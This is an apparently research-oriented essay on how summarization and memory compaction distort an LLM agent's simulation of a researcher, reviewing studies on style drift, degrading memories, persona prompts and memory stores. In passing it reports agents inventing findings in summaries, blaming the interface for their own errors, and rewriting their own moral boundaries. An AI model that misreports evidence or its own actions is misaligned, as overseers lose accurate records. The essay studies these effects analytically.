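> Upon further reflection, the argument proved unpersuasive—its underlying assumptions lacked specificity—and, ultimately, I set it aside.

| Marker | Invented original | Invented rewrite | Average change in van Nuenen's "improve" rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 1 | 0 | −31% |
| First-person pronouns | 4 | 1 | −9% |
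| Letters per word | 4.2 | 6.4 | +8.5% |
| Commas | 0 | 3 | +67% |
| Dashes | 0 | 2 | +326% |

All three models moved all 13 markers in the same direction, whether the prompt said "improve" or just "rewrite". The average effect size (the change divided by a measure of how much the texts vary) was 1.11 for "improve" and 1.16 for "rewrite". Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average by 32%, to 0.76. Under this prompt, two markers reversed direction for GPT-5.4 and Claude: contractions became slightly more common and sentences became shorter. The other markers kept moving the same way. The request cut the increases in emotion words and word length by about 55%, but the losses of first-person pronouns and function words (such as "the" and "of") by only 10–15%. If summarizers respond similarly, an instruction to preserve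 Kessel's voice would do more to prevent embellishment than to prevent losses.

The rewrites also became hard to trace to their authors. For each "improve" rewrite, van Nuenen searched the 300 originals for the one closest in style. That original was the true source for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. The rewrites stayed close to their originals in meaning, though, averaging between 0.84 and 0.90 on a standard similarity score, while random pairs of texts averaged 0.22. An operator who used such a score to check a summary of Kessel could easily miss that a reason had been lost.

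### When "because" disappears

The change closest to a reasoning habit appears in a separate set of five markers of how narrators relate to their own story. Causal connectives such as "because" and "therefore" became rarer (effect size −0.47), while abstract nouns such as "situation" and "realization" became more common (+0.58), as did phrases of hindsight such as "looking back" (+0.49). Van Nuenen describes this as a shift from explicit reasoning to compressed abstraction. Narrators in the rewrites present their understanding of what happened but show less of the reasoning that led to it.

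In the invented example, the original describes how Kessel tested the argument. She reversed its conclusion, found that the premises supported the reversed version too, and identified why. The rewrite gives only her verdict, so an agent that read it would know she had dropped the argument but could not apply the same test to the next one.

Asking the model to keep the author's voice removed 76% of the rise in abstraction, but causal connectives still declined. An operator may therefore have to ask the model to keep the reasons too.

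A rewrite can drop a connective and still give the reason, however, as one of van Nuenen's printed examples shows. An actuary had said that people in the profession develop unusual skills "because of the challenge" of qualifying. Gemini's version says the profession's demands "equip" people with those skills, which removes the connective but keeps the causal claim in the verb. In another printed example, GPT-5.4 adds a "because" to a story about a break-up. The fall in connectives may therefore overstate the loss of reasoning. Asking readers to reconstruct the narrators' reasons from the rewrites would be a more direct test, but van Nuenen did not do this.

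### Does it matter if she stops sounding like herself?

Rewriting is only a proxy for summarizing. These prompts set no limit on length, whereas a scaffold's summary may have to be a tenth as long as its source or much shorter, which leaves less room for both embellishment and explanations. A model polishing a story also has no particular reason to keep the narrator's logic, while a summarizer using Anthropic's developer prompt is instructed to record the rationale for each decision.

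The stories Van Nuenen studied also came from people, whereas a model wrote most of an agent's history. Van Nuenen found the largest changes in the transcribed oral histories and the smallest in the written recollections, which were already close to the style models tend to write in. The agent's own messages may therefore change little in a summary, because the model had already moved away from Kessel's style when it first wrote as her. A colleague's blunt correction or a passage from one of Kessel's letters could lose more of its original style.

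For operators who want Kessel's research decisions, most of these losses, such as her contractions, are harmless. Losing the first-person pronouns may matter more, since without them a summary may no longer present her views as the agent's own.

The opposite failure would be worse. If the agent still wrote like Kessel but had an ordinary researcher's judgement, her colleagues might trust decisions she would never have made because the agent sounded like her. Voice is therefore a poor test of whether the simulation still works.

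### Memories that got worse as models updated them

An agent on a long job works from rewrites of earlier rewrites. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that keep a written memory of lessons from past tasks and revise it as they go. The tasks included household chores in a text-based world (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and puzzles about patterns in colored grids (ARC-AGI Stream).

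The memories typically helped at first and then did harm. In ScienceWorld, scores peaked after about 20 updates and had declined by the hundredth, in some cases to below the score with no memory. In WebShop, an agent succeeded 64% of the time with lessons from 8 examples but 20% of the time with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory.

One experiment with the puzzles ruled out bad source material as the cause. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 puzzles without any memory. It then updated its memory after each one, with the correct solution provided every time. After ten rounds, it could solve only about 53% of them. When it instead wrote lessons from all 19 at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the memory. Testing only puzzles the model had already solved may exaggerate the drop, since it could have solved some by luck. But in ten runs on a larger set of 33 puzzles,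 average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds.

Stronger models had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four of them full control of their own memory files in the OpenCode scaffold. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, and was the only one that still did better than it had without memory. GLM 5.2 ended where it had started, at 22%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended ten points below its starting score.

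To find out which part of the process did the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or do during each update.

| How the agent updated its memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
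| Kept the full records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting in place the most damaging single step, but their figures suggest that seeing the old lessons may do at least as much harm. Forbidding rewriting raised accuracy by about 7 points, and also hiding the old lessons raised it by another 20. In an ordinary second compaction, the summarizer both reads the previous summary and replaces it with a new one. Inspect summarizes only what came after the last summary, which should avoid some of this loss.

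Keeping records also worked well in the other environments, though it was not always the best option. In a WebShop test with GPT-5.4-mini, the average reward was 18 out of 100 with no memory, 23 with distilled workflows and 47 with logs of past episodes. Each log was a summary of one episode, and the agent never merged or revised these summaries. Condensing an episode once therefore seems much safer than repeatedly combining it with others.

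### How a lesson goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three mechanisms behind the decline. None of their agents simulated a person, but Kessel's beliefs, like lessons, are general rules that apply to particular cases, so the same mechanisms could affect those beliefs.

The first is misgrouping, in which a model combines experiences that don't belong together. Agents that had to write lessons after every batch of puzzles often merged different types of puzzle. An agent that could choose what to keep stored examples of all six types, but only after seeing 568 puzzles. A summarizer could similarly group two decisions that Kessel made for different reasons, such as abandoning one experiment because it was badly designed and another because its model was too small.

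Overgeneralizing removes the conditions under which a lesson applies. In a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, a memory that covered all the tasks so far accumulated overgeneralized lessons at about five times the rate of one written afresh for each task. In Kessel's case, "she set this result aside because the effect disappeared with more data" might become "she rejects results from small models". The second version still sounds like her, perhaps more than the first does, but it caricatures her view. Kessel thinks results from small models *almost* never carry over, and an agent with the cruder rule would miss the exceptions.

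The third mechanism is overfitting, in which lessons fit the examples too closely. After repeated practice on one family of puzzles, the agents could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Similarly, an agent that spent a week on a single project might learn what Kessel thinks of that project's experiments but be unable to apply her judgement to a new project.

### Omission, flattening and invention

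A summary can fail to preserve a detail in three ways. Suppose Kessel's agent had written, "I'd bet heavily against this holding in a large model, because the effect shrank every time we added data."

| Outcome | What the summary contains | What the next agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nothing about the bet | Use the persona prompt if it covers the point, or an ordinary opinion if not |
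| Flattening | "The result may not generalize to larger models." | Show the mild caution that most researchers would |
| Invention | "Tests showed that the effect fails in large models." | Treat a guess as a finding and skip the experiment |

A test that counts only surviving details would record all three as losses, but they need different remedies. More space might prevent an omission, but catching an invention requires checking the summary against the original record.

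### What the summary leaves out

Zahn and Chana tested omission with 2,000 made-up facts about drugs. Claude compressed them from 111,000 characters to 3,000 and was then asked 20 questions. It got 40% right and said it didn't have the information for the other 60%.

That 40% can't be a fair estimate for all 2,000 facts, because the summary had only one and a half characters per fact, too few even to list the numbers for 40% of them. In the same researchers' test of four models, accuracy was 0% to 15% after tenfold compression and at most 5% after twentyfold. The more useful result is that Claude recognized what it was missing.

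It did not do so in Zahn and Chana's test of successive compactions, which used unusual project decisions, such as the seven retries. The first compaction erased none of those decisions completely, but once later summaries had lost one, the model used the ordinary default instead. The results probably differ because nobody can guess the measured strength of an invented drug, but there is always a usual number of retries. Kessel's opinions are more like the retries, because a model can produce a reasonable view on almost any research question and so may never notice that hers is missing.

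In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) looked at which details disappear first. They gave a 195-word news article about library repairs to Gemini 3.0 Flash and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI agent, a fresh copy of the same model with the same instruction. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 of the article's 26 details remained, and the text had shrunk to about 50 words. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps.

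The name of the city survived in every run. Hedges and claims made by people, such as a councilman's argument that the schedule was unrealistic, had a half-life of one step, and quotations lasted only slightly longer. Few agents will compact their history 100 times, but losses this early could affect an agent that compacts only twice. The instruction to pass on what is important also resembles a summarization prompt, although these agents had no task to continue and no persona to maintain.

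### Whether the unusual gives way to the typical

Psychologists have long used chains like this, similar to the game of telephone, to study how people change stories. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), repeated transmission can amplify the biases of those who pass a message on, so those biases can be seen in the final versions. If a language model is biased towards what is common in its training text, a chain of summaries should gradually make Kessel more ordinary. Du similarly predicts that repeated summaries would leave agents with a "sanitized, generic version of history".

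Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, from extremely tentative to absolutely certain, and sent each through chains of 100 rewriting steps. On a scale of certainty from 0 to 10, the gap between the most and least certain versions shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60. The versions converged from both directions, and all ten ended near 4.4. Kessel's view of small models differs from her colleagues' mainly in strength, so a summary that moderates it would leave her with roughly the view everyone else in her field holds.

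Less obvious arguments also lost more of their key ideas. The researchers wrote texts that each set out four valid arguments about a policy, two familiar and two that fewer people think of. After 100 steps, the texts contained 25% of the key ideas in the familiar arguments and 14% of those in the others. When each argument had its own text, the two kinds survived about equally well. For example, the environmental case for denser housing kept 34% of its ideas on its own but 14% alongside the other three arguments. Across all eight arguments, sharing a text appeared to hurt the less familiar ones more, but that difference could have been due to chance. An agent's history usually includes Kessel's reasons alongside more conventional ones, so her least conventional reasons may be at a disadvantage.

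*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that people pass on details that fit a stereotype more readily than details that contradict it, and that models show many of the same biases when they summarize. But *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) found that ChatGPT-3 also favored content that contradicts basic ideas about biology. A detail can therefore survive because it is strange. Kessel's most striking quirk might outlast her subtler ones, which would be another way for the agent's portrayal of her to become a caricature.

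*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that chains drift towards characteristic levels of positivity, difficulty and toxicity, which depend on the model and the instructions. The pull was stronger on toxicity than on length. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes research in which repeated paraphrasing often ended up alternating between two versions instead of settling on one. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), longer chains of translations distorted the text more. An operator therefore can't assume that Kessel will drift the same way under every summarizer, and would have to test the one in use.

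### What the summary adds

Ghafouri and Ferrara concluded that the model mainly deleted details from their news article without replacing them with generic content. It added material to other texts. One passage described three viewpoints on data privacy and said that each involved trade-offs. The passage contained no lists, but after 100 steps the resulting texts averaged more than one list or similar structure each. On average, fewer than one of the three viewpoints survived, and the model often presented the issue as an analytical framework instead of a disagreement between people. A summary could similarly turn Kessel's dispute with a colleague into a list of considerations attributed to no one.

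The model also changed the emotions people had expressed. In posts about leaving a job, anger, anxiety and joy usually remained, but only 4% of the posts that expressed disgust still did so at the end, and 61% had become mainly hopeful. If Kessel was dismayed by a result, a later summary might describe her as cautiously optimistic about it.

Instructions to preserve a person can also make a model more likely to invent details. In one of van Nuenen's examples, the narrator worries about a stranger online and sends a message. Asked to keep the author's voice, Claude added "Something inside me shifted" and a reflection on the nature of the narrator's happiness. A summarizer that had to describe Kessel's character might likewise add convincing motives that are not in her record.

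Tests can easily miss such additions. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* notes that Acerbi and Stubbersfield measured how much of the original each retelling kept, while its own analysis also counted what the retellers invented. A check on Kessel's summary would also need to look for statements about her that have no source in the history.

Reading the summary may not reveal these changes. Ghafouri and Ferrara showed people the original texts or versions that had been through the full chain. Readers rated the processed versions as more credible and polished, but remembered fewer facts from them and found them less balanced. Kessel's colleagues might likewise trust a fluent account of her views that had lost what was distinctive about them.

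An omission may do little harm if the persona prompt covers the missing belief. A flattened or invented belief is harder to correct because it stays in the context alongside the original, so the agent has two conflicting accounts of what Kessel thinks.

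## Whether the persona prompt or the accumulated memory governs behaviour

If an agent simulating Dorota Kessel always followed her persona prompt when a distorted summary contradicted it, re-injecting the prompt would be enough and compaction would matter little. Two studies from late 2026 bear on this, and their results seem contradictory at first. One removed the persona prompt and left the history unchanged, while the other kept the prompt but replaced the agent's memory with someone else's.

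### The agent that stopped being Paul

In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated a failure in Paul, a personal agent that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5 and a customized version of OpenClaw. Scheduled messages called heartbeats prompted Paul to check whether anything needed doing. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, the user sent an ordinary greeting through the chat service Discord. The agent denied having direct access to Discord and referred to Paul as someone else. When the user contradicted it, the agent went back to chatting normally.

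The cause was the scaffold, which added the persona prompt when it started the session but not when it resumed it. Compaction was not the cause, because the whole conversation was still in the context. In a reconstruction, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the 21 messages of history stayed the same. From then on, the model had only the scaffold's standard instructions and the conversation history in which it had acted as Paul.

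With the persona prompt in place, none of 46 tests, including a word-for-word replay of the original conversation, produced a failure. This counted against Fraile Navarro's first suspicion, that the repetitive heartbeats were gradually weakening the persona, so the next experiments varied whether the prompt was present.

| Persona prompt | What came before the test message | Result |
|---|---|---|
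| On every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| On the first turn only | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 37 of 40 sessions failed |
| On the first turn only | A conversation rich in Paul's persona | 0 of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else |
| Missing, then restored for the test message | Heartbeats | All 10 agents answered as Paul |

A session failed if the agent sent the user its standard reply to a heartbeat, didn't recognize that the user was talking to it, or treated Paul as someone else. The agent treated Paul as someone else in 31 of the 40 sessions. A single heartbeat was enough, since all ten sessions with only one heartbeat failed. In another test, the researchers removed the prompt and restored it within the same conversation, and all five agents went back to speaking as Paul.

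The third row shows that a persona can persist for a while after its prompt is gone if the recent conversation is full of it. Unlike that conversation, the heartbeats were automated and contained almost nothing about Paul, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. If the content was what mattered, an agent that spends hours reading test results would be more likely to lose its persona than one that spends them talking to Kessel's colleagues.

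### Represented and enacted identity

In the original incident, the user's objection seemed to bring Paul back. The same objection restored normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions, and even that recovery was misleading. When the researchers asked recovered agents "who am I talking to right now?", 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had the prompt on every turn. (Those figures use a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after the coders disagreed about replies mentioning both Paul and Claude. The original scheme gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.)

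When the test message didn't use Paul's name, none of ten other agents without the persona prompt referred to Paul as someone else. But when asked directly who they were, all ten said they were Claude.

Fraile Navarro therefore distinguishes a represented identity from an enacted one. An identity is represented when the context contains information about it, and enacted when the model speaks from it, so that "I" means Paul. After a compaction, an agent could make its own decisions as Claude but still know that Kessel distrusts findings from small models and report this accurately if asked, so it would get full marks on a test of what it knows about Kessel.

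A related gap appears in agents that reload an identity file at the start of every conversation. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, tested three configurations of GPT-5.6 on sixteen invented identities, each with a name, a mission, values and a "parent" identity from which it descended. The agents named the parent in all 48 cases when asked for it directly, but in only one when asked to say in four sentences who they were and where they came from. The wording of the question explains part of this difference. In a follow-up with eight identities, a prompt that listed the fields to mention raised the number of answers with all three required names from zero to seven.

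Zhao and Zhao use "enactment" more strictly, to mean applying an identity's values and working habits to a new decision without copying the language of its profile, which is what Kessel's operators need. Fraile Navarro's experiments scored who the agent took itself to be and whether it recognized its own conversation. An agent could pass by saying "I'm Dorota Kessel" even if it then chose the experiment that anyone in her field would choose.

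### Fifty-one agents and an exchange of memories

The memory study, *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026), examined conduct in a simulated society of 50 agents running on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model. Each agent had a fixed persona prompt and a memory that it wrote itself. The agents had no task and could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats. The transplants used a world with one additional agent, whose persona was strongly authoritarian.

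The first test used saved copies of the agents outside the running world, with 40 tasks that yielded 105 measures of personality and behaviour. Twenty ordinary agents each received the authoritarian agent's memory while keeping their own prompts, and the authoritarian agent received a memory from each of them. On the scale below, 0 is the centre of the ordinary population and 1 is the authoritarian agent at its most extreme.

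| Persona prompt | Memory | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

In these tests, both the persona prompt and the accumulated memory shaped the agent's behaviour, and neither governed it alone. Giving an ordinary agent either the authoritarian agent's prompt or its memory moved the ordinary agent's behaviour more than halfway to the authoritarian agent's. Memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs, but the average difference was small, and all the pairs used the same authoritarian agent, whose memory may have had an unusually strong effect.

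An authoritarian agent's memories also reflected its persona, because the agent had chosen what to record and how to word it. The second and third rows therefore don't cleanly separate the effects of persona and experience.

### What the agents did when the world restarted

Alisch and colleagues then restarted the society for 24 hours from its final saved state. Four agents kept their persona prompts but received another agent's memory and conversation history. Their later behaviour mostly followed the memory and history.

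In the first pair, an ordinary agent swapped pasts with the authoritarian one, which had stopped acting before the original run ended. The ordinary agent then took no actions in 24 hours, compared with 49 when the researchers restarted it unchanged. The agents wrote out their thinking before each decision, and in all 45 of the ordinary agent's turns this text was closer to the authoritarian agent's than to its own. The authoritarian agent, given the ordinary agent's past, took four actions instead of none. This pair is weak evidence, because a model with a long record of inactivity in its context may simply continue the pattern.

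Both agents in the second pair, Leonard and Jacquelynn, were active. The agent with Jacquelynn's prompt and Leonard's memory addressed 1,148 messages to others, compared with 53 when Jacquelynn was restarted unchanged. All 53 went to Jacquelynn's regular partner. Of the 1,148, 10% went to that partner and 37% to Leonard's former partners. Leonard's regular partner, Mary Taylor, stopped writing to the agent with his prompt and began writing to the one with his memory.

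The researchers also swapped this pair's prompts while leaving their memories in place. The next table shows scores averaged over the agents in each kind of swap. A score of 0 means an agent behaved as it did when restarted unchanged, and 1 means it behaved like the agent whose memory or prompt it received.

| Measure | Memory and history exchanged (4 agents) | Prompt exchanged (2 agents) |
|---|---|---|
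| Choice of private messages or public posts | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Thinking written before acting | 0.59 | −0.90 |
| Personality traits expressed | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Number of actions | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The persona prompt affected how much an agent did as strongly as its accumulated memory did, but had little effect on how the agent did it. These averages are only a rough guide because they come from six agents from two pairs in one world, and some scores are missing because the two agents being compared hardly differed.

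Compaction would also change how much the persona prompt matters relative to the accumulated memory. The restarted agents had a full conversation history as well as their memory, and compaction removes most of that history. The earlier tests on saved copies swapped only the memory, which is closer to an agent's situation after compaction, and in those tests the prompt mattered nearly as much as the memory.

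### Who speaks and what the speaker does

The two studies are compatible because they compared the persona prompt with different alternatives. Paul's prompt was missing, and the model reverted to the assistant it was trained to be. Every agent in the society always had a persona prompt, so that study tested whose experiences an agent would act on. The studies also used different measures, since Fraile Navarro asked agents who they were and Alisch and colleagues counted what agents did.

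Alisch and colleagues suggest that the retained prompt shaped an agent's wording, while the transplanted history governed what it said and to whom. Together with Paul's case, this suggests that the prompt determines an agent's identity and the memory determines its actions. That hypothesis is reasonable but doesn't fit all the evidence, because a persona-rich conversation sustained the Paul persona without a prompt, and changing a prompt altered both test answers and activity. The studies also used different models, and nobody has varied the prompt and the memory in one experiment while measuring both identity and decisions.

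*PersonaAgent* (2025), a study of agents that adapt to individual users, found that removing the persona prompt lowered performance, and that removing the memory lowered it more on some tasks.

### Identical agents with different notes

If memory governs behaviour, agents with identical prompts should diverge as their notes accumulate. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) reports this divergence in 13 copies of an agent called Eko, each alone on the same simulated island for 30 hours. Every hour the scaffold cleared the context and reset the island, so only Eko's files carried over. This is harsher than compaction, because Eko lost everything from the conversation that it had not written down.

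All 13 agents began with the same model, instructions and description of Eko as curious and easily bored, but their histories diverged. One spent 25 consecutive hours drawing figures on the ground with blocks, checking its list of earlier figures each time to choose a new one. It never recorded how to jump onto a platform, and never stood on one. Others climbed the island's highest point or invented sports.

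The researchers then erased every mention of a technique for producing extra blocks from one agent's files. Its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on three other tasks didn't change. Another agent had wrongly written that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once that belief was gone. A false statement about Kessel in a summary could be just as persistent, since an agent that believes she rejects a method has no reason to try it.

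The AI Village provides longer-running but less controlled evidence. It is a public project in which models with their own computers pursue shared goals, and according to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*, it has run every weekday since April 2025. Tekofsky's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, written about five months after the project began, explains that each agent keeps a memory file and summarizes it whenever it grows too long. With the system prompt fixed, she writes, an agent's personality depends on what it chooses to record and how it words those notes.

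Her example is an agent that blamed the user interface whenever it misclicked. After dozens of such entries in its memory, it expected the interface to be at fault the next time too. When a person explained that the interface was fine, the correction was one line in a memory that also held 38 recorded errors. Gemini, which had been prone to this, eventually had notes to itself not to get discouraged or blame technical problems. These are Tekofsky's impressions from watching the agents, and without a comparison group they can't show how much the summaries contributed. But Kessel's operators could face the same imbalance if a colleague corrected the agent once after it had logged thirty decisions that Kessel would not have made.

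### A faithful summary in a generic voice

Suppose a summary records Kessel's project accurately but reads as if any competent researcher had written it. Paul's case suggests that the agent would still call itself Kessel as long as her prompt was present on every turn. But the summary would have replaced the kind of conversation that kept Paul in character when his prompt went missing. A scaffold fault that dropped Kessel's prompt could therefore do more harm after a compaction than before it.

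Fraile Navarro cites reports that Claude Code and Pi also failed to restore custom system prompts when users resumed a session. OpenClaw now re-injects the prompt on every turn by default, though an older mode still behaves as it did with Paul. An operator who stops Kessel's agent each evening and resumes it in the morning would need to check what the model receives. How the agent talks would be poor evidence of this, since ten of Paul's counterparts talked normally even though they were Claude.

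The transplants suggest that even with the persona prompt in place, the agent might base its next decision on the record of the work. If that record leaves out Kessel's reasons, it would give the agent little help in choosing a new experiment the way she would.

It is unclear how strongly such a summary would pull the agent away from Kessel. The transplanted memories came from agents with their own personas, whereas a generic summary describes no rival character, so the prompt might prevail more easily. But a summary written in an ordinary researcher's terms may lead the agent to continue as an ordinary researcher. *MemoryForge* (2026), which gives simulated people invented life histories, provides a little evidence for this. Removing detail from those histories appeared to make the agents' behaviour more generic. The broadest layer, which summarises whole periods of a life, mattered especially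 for staying in character, so a short text can help a great deal if it is about the person.

### Tests before and after a compaction

No published study appears to have compacted a simulated person's context during a run and then tested the person again. Such a test would need an uncompacted copy for comparison, because agents also change for other reasons. In *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), some agents rewrote their own moral boundaries after reflecting on their memories, even though they could still see their original profiles.

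Two studies have examined how compaction affects a model's own character. In one, Sourati and colleagues sorted their data agents by working style and compared runs with and without compaction. Among the agents they call investigators, each kind of shift from one type of behaviour to another affected fewer than 2.5% of runs. Among those that tended to stop early, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23% with compaction. Compaction therefore seems to disturb weak working habits more than strong ones, though the models already had these habits and had not been asked to imitate a person.

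*ContextEcho*, by Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), is the nearest thing to a direct test. They collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, which included 169 compactions, and copied the conversation before and after each compaction. They asked each copy questions such as which programming language it liked best, then discarded it so the questions couldn't affect the session. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they resembled a standard AI assistant's manner. The average change across a compaction was −0.03, well within the margin of 0.08 that the researchers had set in advance as negligible.

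Compaction had little to undo in these sessions. Across all 57, the model used for the compaction test had moved only 0.165 points away from the assistant's manner on average, and judges from different model families disagreed about whether it had moved at all. Long coding work can make models more likely to state their own preferences, and in one session 17 of 23 models moved at least 0.30 points.

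The result is also what we would expect if the character were stored in the weights, which compaction doesn't change. Ding and colleagues found that text from an unrelated coding session shifted the model's manner about as much as its own session did. So the effect depended on the general kind of work in the context, which any summary of a coding session would preserve. Kessel's agent depends on particulars, such as which result she set aside and what she told a colleague about it, and a summary can lose those and still read like research.

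## Memory designs that could keep the individual

An operator can protect these details by storing them where the summarizer can't change them, or by changing when compaction happens and what it removes. Researchers have built both kinds of system, mostly to preserve facts and instructions, so their results only suggest what each design would do for Dorota Kessel.

### A persona file that never changes

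The simplest design is to write a description once and re-inject it after every compaction. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) tested re-injection with a coding agent that read ten invented facts, such as a rollback deadline, in a file that the researchers deleted immediately afterwards. When the agent had only summaries, none of the ten facts were in its context after 106 of 108 compactions. When the scaffold re-injected the facts from a store, all ten were present after each of 138 compactions.

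A file like this would preserve Kessel's doubt about small models, her preference for reruns and her habit of reversing conclusions, if someone had written them down. A page of text takes up less than 1% of a 100,000-token context. But the file would not preserve views that she or the agent formed during the work.

It could even block them. Suppose the real Kessel sees the results of a rerun on Wednesday. She tells the agent that she now expects a small-model finding to carry over if the effect grew steadily across three model sizes. Her message is part of the history, so the next compaction may drop it, but the file will still come back after every compaction with her old opinion. Any mistake in the file would keep coming back too.

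Short lists of traits can also reduce a person to a caricature. *MemoryForge* points out that a cautious person who was once defrauded by a friend behaves differently from one who grew up in a risk-averse household, though "cautious" describes both. "Sceptical of small models" is incomplete in the same way. A better file would explain why Kessel doubts them and describe a case where she set that doubt aside.

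### A store the summarizer can't edit

Wang and colleagues keep users' instructions in a separate list that can grow during the run. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message and adds any lasting instruction to the list. The scaffold attaches the list to the summary, and the summarizer never rewrites it.

| History | Instructions kept by summaries | Instructions kept by the list | Compliance with the summary alone | Compliance with the list added | Compliance with the instruction placed just before the question |
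|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using agents | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Research agents | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| Ordinary chats | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

Scores near 54% are only slightly better than guessing between the two possible answers. The list raised compliance almost to the level in the last column, which is about the best the model could do. The extractor needed no training and took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history.

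This design would probably catch a colleague's correction to Kessel's agent. It would miss most of what the agent worked out as Kessel, because it reads only user messages. The research histories averaged about 310 turns, only one of them from the user. An extractor for beliefs, priorities and habits would have to read the other turns too, and look for different things in them.

| Kind of entry | What it records | Example |
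|---|---|---|
| Belief | The claim, how strongly she holds it, and any exceptions | Small-model findings almost never carry over, except when the effect grew steadily across three sizes |
| Priority | The options she had and what she gave up | Reran a colleague's failed experiment instead of starting a new one that was more likely to succeed |
| Habit | The occasion, the steps and a real example | When an argument persuades her, she tries the opposite conclusion on the same premises, as she did on Tuesday |

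When the extractor reads the agent's turns, it may see only the finished messages, because some providers encrypt the model's private reasoning. The operators could have the agent write a sentence or two explaining each decision, but the stated reason may not be the one that produced the decision.

The other difficulty is more serious, because the agent only simulates Kessel and may voice opinions that aren't hers. If the model lapses into an ordinary researcher's opinion, the extractor could record it as Kessel's, and the scaffold would then re-inject it after every compaction. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes compaction errors as silent and compounding, and a protected store could make such an error permanent. Even deleting the entry might not be enough, because *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) explains that information in an agent's context spreads into its summaries and plans, which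 remain after the original record is deleted. Each entry therefore needs a source, and anything that came only from the agent should count as provisional until a person confirms it.

### Searching a complete log

Storage is cheap, so a scaffold could keep everything and let the agent look things up. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) tested this with a system called GrepMem, which summarizes the context as usual but also copies every message and tool result into a plain text file. After the first compaction, the agent can search that file for words or patterns and read the matching lines.

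The same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained to work with each of several memory methods. In ContextBench, it read up to 968,000 tokens of records and then answered questions about exact values and log entries. With GrepMem, it correctly answered 97.4% of the questions about values and 95.3% of those about logs. It scored 13.9% and 6.6% with summaries alone, and 20.7% and 6.6% when old tool outputs were hidden.

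GrepMem's advantage was much smaller when a summary could hold the answer. On questions about recorded agent runs, many of which concerned causes or changes of state, GrepMem scored 46.1% and summaries 45.2%, although GrepMem used 2.3 times as many tokens. Searching also seems to require training. In a test where agents researched three questions at once, GrepMem scored 40.9% before training, compared with 45.2% for summaries, but beat summaries by 8.8 points after training.

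A complete log would preserve every argument Kessel's agent reversed, but those arguments are harder to find than facts. GrepMem's instructions recommend searching for exact strings the agent has already seen, such as names, numbers and dates. Kessel's habit has no such string, because the agent might write "what if it's the other way round" in one passage and set out the opposite argument without announcing it in another. The agent could retrieve a failure rate by searching for the experiment's name, but a search for "reverse" might find nothing.

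The agent also needs a reason to search. It would notice a missing failure rate when writing a report, but nothing would alert it to a missing habit.

*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du et al., 2026) measured a similar failure with 125 personal facts. In one case, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but the request doesn't mention nuts, so a search based on the request is unlikely to find the allergy.

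| How the model got the fact | Applied it to the indirect question |
|---|---|
| Already in its context | 84.0% |
| In a profile that was always visible | 68.8% |
| Retrieved by the best search configuration | 16.0% |

The same search systems could recall up to 100% of the facts when asked for them directly, so an agent could answer perfectly about Kessel's habits without still using them. The visible profile worked much better, which suggests keeping her few most important traits in the context and leaving only the details to search.

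Search can also miss a change of mind. *Knowing the Store* (2026) gives the example of a user who plans a hike and then cancels it. The agent finds the plan, never looks for a cancellation, and answers as though the hike were still on. A search for Kessel's views on small models might similarly return dozens of old doubts and miss Wednesday's message.

Better labels for removed text would help the agent find it again. *Context as an Environment* (2026) describes Scroll, which has the model write a short headline with each response and keeps an index of these headlines when it removes old text. Each headline records the task, the verified state, the next action and a status. For Kessel, operators could add a field for how she tested the argument, so the agent could find examples without guessing their wording.

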